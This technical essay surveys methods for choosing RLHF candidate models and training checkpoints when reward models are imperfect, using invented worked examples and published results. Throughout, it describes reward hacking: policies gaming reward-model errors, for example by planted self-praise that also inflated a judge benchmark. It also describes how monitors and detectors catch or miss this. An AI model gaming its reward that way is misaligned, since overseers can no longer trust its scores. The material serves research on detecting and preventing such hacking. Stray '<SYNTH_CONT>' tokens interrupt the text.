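The worst-member rule works only if at least one reward model doesn't overrate the candidate. With five reward models whose errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 32. If the errors are instead normally distributed around zero, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the chance is 1 in 6. At that correlation, adding more reward models of the same kind lowers the chance slowly, and with nine it is still 1 in 10.

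No general theory gives the right λ, because a reward model's error isn't normal with a known standard deviation. A developer with good records can choose λ using earlier candidates whose true values people have measured. The right choice is the smallest λ that kept the lower bound below the true value as often as the developer requires. Checking a 95% requirement takes several dozen past candidates, which must have been trained similarly to the current ones.

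### When caution rejects a real improvement

Caution can hold back progress. The labelled data usually come from models close to the incumbent, so the margin of error tends to be wide for a candidate that writes very differently and is zero for a copy of the incumbent. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that optimism may do better when the data contain few trials of the good options, because those options are then the most uncertain. If the reward models' errors averaged zero and the developer had no other information, choosing B over C would lose 0.10 of true value on average, and a developer who made such choices at every release would lose a little more each time.

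There are two replies, and both concede part of the objection. One is that the margin of error should depend on what the labelled data cover, which isn't the same as closeness to the old model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a bound that shows the difference. In its one-step form, it applies when a reward model's error is a weighted sum of the features in a response's embedding. Let Δ be the candidate's average embedding minus the incumbent's, e the error on a labelled response, and Σ the average of zzᵀ over the labelled data. Then

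$$|\text{error in the lead}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}$$

The labelled data need to cover only the direction in which the candidate's average has moved. This is true even if the candidate produces responses that never occur in the data, where the earlier bound based on probability ratios gave no limit.

A large change can therefore be safer than a small one. In the earlier two-feature example, a candidate could move 25 times as far in length as in confident tone for the same uncertainty. But the bound fails if the error isn't a weighted sum of the features.

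A wide margin of error can also be a reason to collect labels before rejecting the candidate. If trusted labels narrowed C's width from 0.75 to below 0.28 and its estimated lead stayed at 0.70, its lower bound would exceed B's. If the labels instead showed that the reward model overrates one of C's habits, the developer would avoid a bad choice. Without labels, the average loss of 0.10 is probably an overestimate, since training pushes a candidate towards reward model errors that favour it.

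### Cautious ensembles under optimisation

The best-known experiments on these rules apply them to choosing responses and to training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold reward model experiment of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five proxy reward models on all the labels, varying only the random seed. In a second version, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among raters.

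One study compared three ways of combining each response's scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting λ times the variance from the average.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules, including the plain average, raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, though, the plain average eventually overoptimised, while the two cautious rules did not. An average goes wrong when one reward model overrates a response by enough to outweigh the others, and noisy training labels make the reward models disagree more.

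All the rules worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the lowest score or the penalised average reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A policy trained against a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced its performance significantly. The overoptimisation that remained without the penalty may come from errors that all five proxies shared, since they started from the same pretrained network.

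The results didn't depend much on ensemble size or λ. Ensembles of four and five performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and 0.5 did best in the best-of-n experiments.

That number doesn't transfer to other reward models. C still scores highest under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, by 0.64 to 0.60, and B wins only if λ exceeds about 0.94. Doubling every score would halve that threshold, because the means would double and the variances would quadruple. The threshold for a penalty on the standard deviation wouldn't change.

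To build their ensemble, Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each, so that the policies' errors from noisy labels are independent. A response is likely under the combined model only if it is likely under every policy. In their tests, this method consistently improved on Direct Preference Optimization for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and also did well at 34 billion. Coste and colleagues did not split the data because each reward model becomes less accurate when it learns from fewer comparisons. Neither design protects against a mistake that most raters make.

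### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Ensembles take a lot of compute. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) propose a penalty that needs only one reward model. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response, using ordinary responses from the language model that will later supply the samples. The network predicts less accurately for unusual responses than for familiar ones, so its squared error serves as the measure of uncertainty. The final score is the reward model's score minus λ times this error.

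To test the method, Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generate up to 512 responses to each question with a known answer, then picked one. They trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the response picked from 512 was correct.

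| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer responses and then declined, while accuracy with the penalty was higher than that peak. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it with the penalty. On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most familiar response gave 13 times as many correct answers as relying on the reward model.

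Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first out of 1,000 by the reward model's score and 996th after the penalty. A short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. A response in the wrong format is unfamiliar and likely to be marked wrong, so the penalty may partly be detecting bad formatting. It is less clear that unfamiliarity would indicate a bad answer to an open-ended question.

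Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original model's. They consider it too conservative because it penalises all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their own penalty could have a similar effect on finished models, because it measures how far a response departs from what one particular model normally writes, which fine-tuning is meant to change. If the second network learned from the starting model's responses, selecting by the penalty alone would tend to favour the candidate that had changed least. For choosing among candidates, it would make more sense to train that network on the responses that people labelled.

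### One formula behind several rules

The highest mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution p over possible scores r. An imagined adversary may swap p for a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The worst case is then

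$$\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} \;=\; -\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \;=\; \mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\dots$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p. The adversary's best choice of Q multiplies the probability of each score r by a factor proportional to exp(−r/β), which shifts weight towards low scores. If β is very large, the adversary barely changes p, and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty for changing p disappears, and the result approaches the lowest possible score. If p is normal, the terms after the variance term are zero, which leaves the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

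The formula also works for whole candidates. Treating the five average scores of each candidate as equally likely gives:

| β | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.420 | 0.600 | 0.700 | C |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.597 | 0.643 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.419 | 0.593 | 0.589 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.566 | 0.391 | B |
| near zero | 0.390 | 0.470 | 0.300 | B |

The exact formula never chooses A, whatever the value of β, because its result rises whenever any reward model's score rises, and all five reward models score B above A. A strong enough penalty on the variance or standard deviation can rank A above B. It can also give a candidate a value below every reward model's score. At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives C a value of 0.135, although no reward model scored it below 0.30.

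The formula does not specify how much caution to apply. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, but only for simplicity, and a developer comparing finished candidates has no such coefficient to use. They also point out that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper, without an adversary, gives the formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the score. The mathematics therefore does not show that caution is better than optimism, and the paper reports no experiments.

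### Applying the rules to finished models

Most of this evidence concerns rules that work on one response at a time. A developer who chooses a candidate by applying them to each response will penalise disagreements between reward models that cancel out over all prompts. Suppose one reward model scores a candidate's responses 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, and a second does the reverse. Each gives the candidate an average of 0.5, so its worst-member score is 0.5. If the developer instead takes the lower score on each prompt and then averages, the result is 0. As with the standard deviation, the developer should apply the rule to each reward model's average over all prompts.

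Developers also choose from fewer options, usually a few dozen candidates at most. Best-of-12,500 picks the highest-scoring of 12,500 responses, so it is more likely to pick one that the reward model overrates. A developer's final choice is therefore less likely to cause failures that appear only under extreme selection. But the candidates may already have these failures, because training has optimized them for high scores over many steps.

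The training method also affects how much can be learned from disagreement among reward models. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy against the plain average with noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its initial value. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. The penalised policy performed better, but it had also learned to produce responses on which the five reward models agree, including any that they all overrate. If C had come from such a run, the same reward models might have given it similar scores, and the lower-bound rule would have chosen it with little penalty. A developer who trains with a cautious reward should therefore compare the candidates using reward models that were not used in training, preferably ones built on a different pretrained network.

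## Choosing a checkpoint within one training run

A developer may also have to choose among checkpoints from a single run. Training raises the proxy score almost until the end, so choosing by that score usually means choosing the last checkpoint. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) lists harder checkpoint selection among the problems caused by *reward hacking*, the common term for training that raises the score through the reward model's errors.

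The table shows five checkpoints on the invented reinforcement-learning curve from earlier (α = 1, β = 0.4). The proxy score is proportional to the square root of the KL distance.

| Checkpoint | KL distance (nats) | Proxy score | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |

Checkpoint 5 has the highest proxy score but has kept only 62% of checkpoint 3's gain. The lower-bound rule would pick an earlier checkpoint only if the reward models' scores moved further apart as quality fell. Other rules are to stop at a maximum KL distance, when scores on a separate evaluation start to fall, or when responses start to become unusual inputs for the reward model.

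### A cap on KL distance

The simplest rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest proxy score within a maximum KL distance. This is usually the last checkpoint before the limit. The rule assumes that the reward model stays accurate enough up to the limit and that the developer knows roughly where to set it.

The cap doesn't have to be exact. In the table, a cap of 10 or 40 nats instead of 20 loses less than 8% of the best gain. But the best cap depends heavily on the reward model. If β were 0.5, the gain would peak at 7.4 nats, and a cap of 40 nats would keep only 36% of that peak. The data-dependent bound from Aouad and colleagues is too idealised to set the cap, so a developer would need trusted measurements from earlier runs with the same method and similar data.

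The right distance can also differ between kinds of prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B against a standard reward model, once with a KL penalty and once without. They also trained a third policy against a reward model of their own design, and GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the other two. On ordinary requests for help, the third policy won 40.5% of comparisons and lost 20.1% against the unpenalised policy, but won 63.1% and lost 12.1% against the penalised one, so the penalty seems to have made the policy worse. The same penalty helped a great deal on prompts that test for harmful answers, where the third policy won 69.2% and lost 6.5% against the unpenalised policy, but won only 25.1% and lost 27.3% against the penalised one. This experiment used a penalty during training, but setting a single cap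 on distance for all prompts involves the same trade-off.

One cap doesn't suit different training methods either, because reinforcement learning uses more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n changes the policy only by ranking whole responses by score, so little of its distance comes from changes that don't improve the score. On the invented curves, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats for best-of-n and 20 nats for reinforcement learning. A cap of 20 nats would be ideal for reinforcement learning, but a policy that followed the best-of-n curve to that distance would have a gain of 0.47 instead of 1.25 at its peak.

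Response length matters too, because the KL distance adds up over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here y_{<t} is the part of the response before token t. With an average divergence of 0.02 nats per token, a policy that writes 200 tokens is 4 nats from the starting model, and one that writes 1,000 tokens is 20 nats away. A training method that produces longer answers will therefore reach the cap sooner than another method, even if its divergence per token is no higher.

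A more serious problem is that KL distance measures how much the output has changed and not how much harm the change does. Suppose a policy now begins every answer with a phrase that the starting model used 1% of the time. That adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, and may make no difference to quality. Now suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks about a drug dose. The starting model gave a certain dangerous answer to such prompts once in 10,000 times, and the new policy always gives it. The added distance is

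$$0.001 \times \log 10{,}000 \approx 0.009 \text{ nats}$$

which is 500 times less than the harmless phrase added. A tighter cap doesn't solve this, since the same change on a rarer kind of prompt would fit within it. Measuring the distance separately for each sensitive topic would reveal the change, but only if the developer had thought of the topic beforehand.

### Stopping when a separate evaluation turns down

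A second rule is to track checkpoint quality directly, using an evaluation that isn't part of the training reward. It assumes that the evaluation measures what the developer cares about, that its noise is small compared with the decline in quality, and that quality doesn't recover after it falls.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule for computing clusters shared by many training runs. The rule stops a run after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint so far. They tested it only in simulation, on artificial training curves. In 60% of the simulated runs with human feedback, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped. In the other 40%, the score kept rising until the end, apart from noise.

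When the model was evaluated after every 15% of a run, the rule stopped 99.3% of the runs that went bad and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at 65% of its length caught all the bad runs but ended 64.5% of the healthy ones early. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the bad runs, because the loss levelled off at about the same point in bad and healthy runs.

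Noise in the evaluation made detection worse:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Bad runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The simulated drops after the peak ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, so the last row has noise as large as some of the declines.

The rule acted sooner when evaluations were more frequent. It saved 24.1% of the planned computing time with an evaluation after every 5% of a run, 9.9% after every 15%, and 0.7% after every 30%. The last figure is so low because the rule stops a run only after two falls in a row, and evaluating every 30% leaves only one or two evaluations after the peak. Zhang and colleagues measured only computing time when they varied the frequency, so their results don't show how many more healthy runs the rule would stop with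 frequent evaluation.

Stopping a run whenever three consecutive scores are in falling order could cause many false stops. If a run's true quality has levelled off and only independent noise moves the score, any three consecutive scores have a 1/6 probability of being in falling order. The chance of at least one such sequence is 52% over six evaluations and 97% over twenty. False stops were less likely in the simulation because the healthy runs kept improving. A developer who evaluates often should require a longer decline before stopping, or one that is large compared with the noise.

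Stopping early also rules out any later checkpoint that might have been better. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared early stopping with finishing the run and choosing a checkpoint afterwards. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger one on images. Choosing afterwards by the measure they cared about often worked as well as choosing by validation loss, or better. Using that measure to decide when to stop sometimes led to worse checkpoints. These were ordinary classifiers with correct labels, but the distinction between choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop applies to any noisy score. If a developer can finish the run, it is safer to save all the checkpoints and compare them later. The best evaluation score will still overestimate that checkpoint's quality on average, because of the optimizer's curse.

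### Locating the start of reward hacking

A separate evaluation does not help if it overrates the same feature as the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this by planting a known bias in the reward. One language-model judge scored each response against a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

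They then tested the finished models on other benchmarks. IFBench checks whether a response follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard uses a language-model judge to compare responses. The table gives results for one feature in the instruction-following runs.

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained on the rubric score alone | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

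On Arena-Hard, the self-praising model scored slightly higher than the other two, although it had become much worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that its new behavior matched the preferences of the benchmark's judge.

Because the researchers knew which feature had been planted, they could estimate when hacking began. They looked for the first step at which two smoothed measures both passed their thresholds: the gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and how often the feature appeared in high-scoring responses. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common answer. Across six runs with the same model, training method and bonus, the estimated start ranged from step 68 to step 478. A fixed number of steps that suits one run can therefore be far too many for another.

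Hacking tended to start sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and it took hold only at steps 460 and 478. In three other runs, two with a bonus for certain words and one with a bonus for blessings, the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and hacking began by step 116. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is a warning, because it is hard for a reward model to distinguish quality from a habit that usually accompanies it.

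The same team built a language-model agent to detect hacking from the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores in a training log. It compares early and late responses, proposes a suspicious habit and searches for the step where that habit began to spread. The best version missed the estimated start by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. One run accounted for 82 of those steps, and in that run the 12 threshold pairs themselves placed the start anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Two simpler monitors that checked each step separately found no hacking in three of the six runs.

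Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. Quality also doesn't necessarily peak when hacking starts, since a policy can keep improving for a while as hacking spreads. A developer can therefore use the detector to decide which stretch of the run to examine, but not to pick the best checkpoint within it.

### Stopping when responses become outliers

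Miao and colleagues look for a warning sign in the reward model's internal representation of a response. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response into a list of numbers s and calculates the score from s alone. Its training objective favours information that predicts people's choices and penalises any other information about the text. Their measure of reward hacking, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability or MOP, takes four steps:

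1. Encode a large set of the starting model's responses, and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations.
2. For each response from a checkpoint, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean, D² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ).
3. If the starting model's representations are roughly normal, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as s has entries. Count the response as an outlier if a distance that large would have a probability below 1%.
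4. MOP is the share of the checkpoint's responses that are outliers. An unchanged model would have a MOP of about 1%.

D² uses the covariance matrix to scale each change by the normal variation in that direction. Suppose s has two uncorrelated entries with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The 1% threshold for D² is then 9.21. A shift of 2 in the first entry gives a D² of 4, which is below the threshold, while a shift of 0.5 in the second gives 25 and makes the response an outlier.

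In runs with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, MOP stayed low at first and rose sharply later. Policies trained against a standard reward model also declined relative to the starting model late in training. Miao and colleagues therefore recommend MOP as a signal for early stopping.

In these experiments, GPT-4 judged which responses were better and labelled responses as hacked if they showed known patterns such as excessive caution, repetition or missing the point of the question. The evidence shows that outliers match the responses GPT-4 labelled as hacked. If GPT-4 overrates a habit that the reward model also overrates, neither its comparisons nor its labels would reveal it.

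The rule also requires an InfoRM model, which a developer would have to train as a monitor, because outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Even then, the rule assumes that hacked responses are outliers and real improvements are not. MOP could rise because a policy learned a useful new way of answering, and it might not rise if a policy hacked the reward by slightly exaggerating a familiar habit. MOP is also less informative if training already penalised the same distance, as one of the paper's methods does, because a low value is then partly a result of the penalty.

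### Judging checkpoints by the hardest questions

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose a checkpoint from the training log alone, without running the model on a validation set. For each checkpoint, the method takes the questions from the preceding 100 training steps and ranks them by the policy's uncertainty, measured as the average of −log p over the tokens of its answers, where p is the probability the policy gave to each token. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on the most uncertain few per cent of questions. The idea is that success on hard questions is better evidence of a model's general ability than success on easy ones.

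They trained three models of up to 1 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, saved ten checkpoints per run, and tested the selected checkpoints on four benchmarks. Of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark for each training set, the method was best or roughly tied for best in 6 on the first set, 9 on the second and 5 on the third. On the second set, choosing by reward on a separate validation set was never best, and taking the last checkpoint was best in two cases.

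Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The method also requires choosing what share of questions to count. Nguyen and colleagues chose this share based on accuracy on MATH-500, which was also one of the four test benchmarks, so the comparison slightly favours their method.

The results may not carry over to learned rewards. These problems have checkable answers, so a high reward on a hard question means the policy solved it. A reward model may be least accurate on the questions that are hard for the policy, and an average over those questions would then give its errors more weight. The policy's uncertainty doesn't reveal these errors, because it measures uncertainty in the policy's output, not in the reward model's score.

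### Averaging the weights of several reward models

Ramé and colleagues try to make the choice of checkpoint less critical by improving the reward that drives training. Their method, WARM, fine-tunes M reward models from the same pretrained network. The runs see the data in different orders, use slightly different settings and can begin from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage. The method then averages the weights φ of the reward models, number by number:

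$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The result is one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals, while an ordinary ensemble has to run all M. Averaging the weights works because the models were fine-tuned from a common starting point, which leaves them similar enough that averaging two of them gives a model at least as accurate as the two are on average. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. Ramé and colleagues also argue that each reward model memorises different mislabelled examples, so averaging the weights weakens the effect of those examples and keeps what the models have in common.

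On a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to a language model that stood in for human raters. In longer runs, the score from a separate control reward model first rose and then fell. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised this score and delayed its decline.

A delay gives the developer more good checkpoints to choose from, but the last checkpoint can still be a bad one. WARM also can't remove errors that all the reward models share. It requires the models to start from the same pretrained network, and results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this makes shared errors more likely.

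The advantage of averaging weights over ordinary ensembles, which average scores, is also uncertain. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging weights was about as accurate as averaging scores on unfamiliar summaries, and slightly better in places. Miao and colleagues compared policies trained with each method against a policy trained with InfoRM, using four language models, four sets of prompts, and GPT-4 as the judge. In all 16 cases, the InfoRM policy beat the policy trained with averaged weights (WARM) more often than it beat the one trained with averaged scores.

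An averaged reward model gives only one score, so a developer can't use disagreement between models to estimate uncertainty. The developer can keep the original reward models and compare checkpoints after training by how much these models' scores differ, but their agreement means less once the policy has trained against the averaged model.

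## Checking each candidate against trusted labels

Cautious selection rules can miss an error that all the reward models share. To find such an error, a developer needs *trusted labels*, costly judgements from experts or a stronger evaluator that serve as the standard. Few developers can afford them for every response, but a few hundred per candidate can show how far the candidate's reward-model scores are off on average.

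### Adding the average residual

The *residual* of a response is its trusted label minus its proxy score. If the reward model gives an answer 0.8 and an expert gives it 0.5 on the same scale, the residual is −0.3. Suppose the developer scores N of a candidate's responses and collects trusted labels Y for n others. The corrected estimate of the candidate's value is

$$\hat V_{\text{PP}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x_j,y_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i - r(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

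which is the mean proxy score plus the mean residual. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. If the labelled responses are a random sample of the candidate's own responses, the estimate is right on average however bad the reward model is. Any error in the first term appears in the second with the opposite sign.

A good proxy makes the labels go further. The standard error of the estimate is

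$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}}$$

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy scores and σ_ε that of the residuals. Suppose the scores and the labels both have a standard deviation of 1, and the residuals have one of 0.5. With 10,000 scores and 100 labels, the standard error is 0.051. Averaging the labels alone would take nearly 400 of them to do as well. If the residuals vary more than the labels do, the developer is better off ignoring the proxy.

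In the running example, experts compare each candidate's answers with the incumbent's answers to the same prompts and record the candidate's lead on the reward models' scale. The proxy score is the average lead across the five reward models. The audit gives these invented results:

| Candidate | Mean proxy score | Standard deviation of the five reward models | Mean residual | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
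| A | 0.42 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.09 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.60 | 0.10 |

The order is now A, B, C, the reverse of the order by proxy score. C's large residual is not very surprising, because the reward models disagreed about C. They agreed closely about B, but even the lowest of their five scores for B (0.47) is almost twice B's corrected value. Because the models shared this error, their disagreement didn't reveal it, and both shrinkage and the lower-bound rule with λ = 2 put B first.

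The corrected values are also uncertain. With a residual standard deviation of 0.5 and 100 labels per candidate, each mean residual has a standard error of 0.05. If the two candidates' errors are independent, the gap of 0.12 between A and B has a standard error of 0.071, which gives z ≈ 1.7. If A and B were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. With 400 labels per candidate, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.035 and z rises to about 3.4, if the estimates stay the same. A developer planning the audit would need about 270 labels per candidate for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.12 at the usual 5% level.

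Labelling both candidates' answers to the same prompts can reduce the number of labels needed. If A's and B's residuals on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels per candidate give z ≈ 2.4 instead of 1.7.

The developer also has to divide the budget between labels and scores. For a fixed budget, the formula for the standard error is smallest when

$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\sigma_r}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a score}}{\text{cost of a label}}}$$

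If a label costs 16 times as much as a score and the standard deviation of the residuals is half that of the scores, the best ratio is one label for every eight scores. If a label instead costs 1,000 times as much, the best ratio is about one label for every 63 scores.

### Reusing labels from an older model

A developer who already has thousands of labelled answers from the incumbent can't safely reuse them to avoid paying for new ones, because those labels measure the reward model's error only on the incumbent's answers. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the prediction-powered estimate is then wrong by the difference between the incumbent's mean residual and the candidate's. If the incumbent's mean residual is 0 and C's is −0.60, the estimate for C is 0.60 too high. More labels from the incumbent don't remove this error. In a simulation by Xiang and colleagues with a fixed,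 faulty proxy, the estimate barely improved as the number of old labels grew.

Old labels used this way can't change a ranking either. The developer would add the same average residual to every candidate's score, so C would still come first.

*Importance weighting* tries to make the old answers representative of the new model. Let μ be the model that wrote the labelled answers. Each label gets a weight equal to how many times more likely the candidate is to write that answer:

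$$\hat V_{\text{IW}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,Y_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

An answer that the candidate gives three times as often as the old model did counts three times. The estimate is right on average if the weights are correct and the old model had some chance of writing any answer the candidate could write.

A *doubly robust* estimate applies the weights to the residuals and adds the mean proxy score on the candidate's own responses:

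$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x_j,y_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[Y_i-r(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

The name refers to the two ways the estimate can be right. If the reward model is correct on average for every answer, the residuals average zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the weighted residuals average to the candidate's own mean residual, which corrects the reward model's error. If both are wrong, the estimate is not guaranteed to be right.

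These estimates also work with human rankings. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that writes several answers in order of its own preference and a person who reorders them. A policy's value is the probability that its first answer is also the person's first choice. The person's choice depends on which answers are in the list but not on their order, so the weights can compare the probabilities of unordered sets instead of ordered lists. This makes the weights less extreme.

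In simulations with seven possible answers per query, Bhargava and colleagues compared how well several estimates ranked five policies. The doubly robust estimate with set-based weights was always among the best. Relying on the reward model alone worked just as well when the reward model had the right form. They also used 500 real prompts to estimate the values of mixtures of two language models, Phi3 and Llama3, and ordinary importance weighting had the largest errors. Each of these prompts had only seven possible answers, which makes overlap far easier than when models write freely.

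Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the estimator for such pairs. It estimates how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to those of the old policy, which wrote the labelled pairs. The estimate converges to the true rate if either the preference model or the estimated probabilities of the old policy are correct. When Xu, Ye and colleagues use it for training, they cap the weights to avoid extreme values.

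### Why long answers break the weights

An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the old model's answers are on average 0.02 nats per token less likely under the candidate, a typical answer of 200 tokens has a weight of about 0.018, and one of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about two in a billion. The weights must average 1 over all the answers the old model could write, so a few extremely rare answers have enormous weights.

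Most samples won't contain any of those rare answers. In those samples, the weighted residuals add up to almost zero, so the doubly robust estimate is close to the uncorrected proxy score. In the few samples that do contain one, that single answer dominates the estimate.

Developers often divide the weights by their total, which is called *self-normalised* importance weighting. This stops the estimate from shrinking towards zero but doesn't spread the weight over more answers. The usual measure of that spread is the effective sample size:

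$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of 100 answers has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have weights of 0.5, the effective sample size (ESS) is about 4, so the developer has paid for 100 labels but learns about as much as from four.

With a language model, a developer can usually get around this problem by running the candidate, scoring its answers and labeling a few of them. That is often not an option in medicine or robotics, but a language model can easily generate new answers, and only the trusted labels are expensive.

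### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared these approaches on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Five systems answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B, the base system
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
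- a system set up to give confusing, low-quality answers

GPT-5 scored every answer, and its scores served as the trusted standard. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which costs about a sixteenth as much. The experiments varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the share with trusted labels from 5% to 100%, with 50 random repetitions of each combination.

Before averaging the judge's scores, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated them, which means converting each score to the trusted label that usually goes with it. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose answers with judge scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have average labels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Because the average label falls between scores 2 and 3, the method gives both scores the value 0.45, assuming each has the same number of answers. Averaging the labels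 in this way keeps the overall average equal to that of the labels. A second version first predicts the label from the judge's score and the answer's length together, then applies isotonic regression to the ranking of those predictions. This version can correct for a judge that favours long answers.

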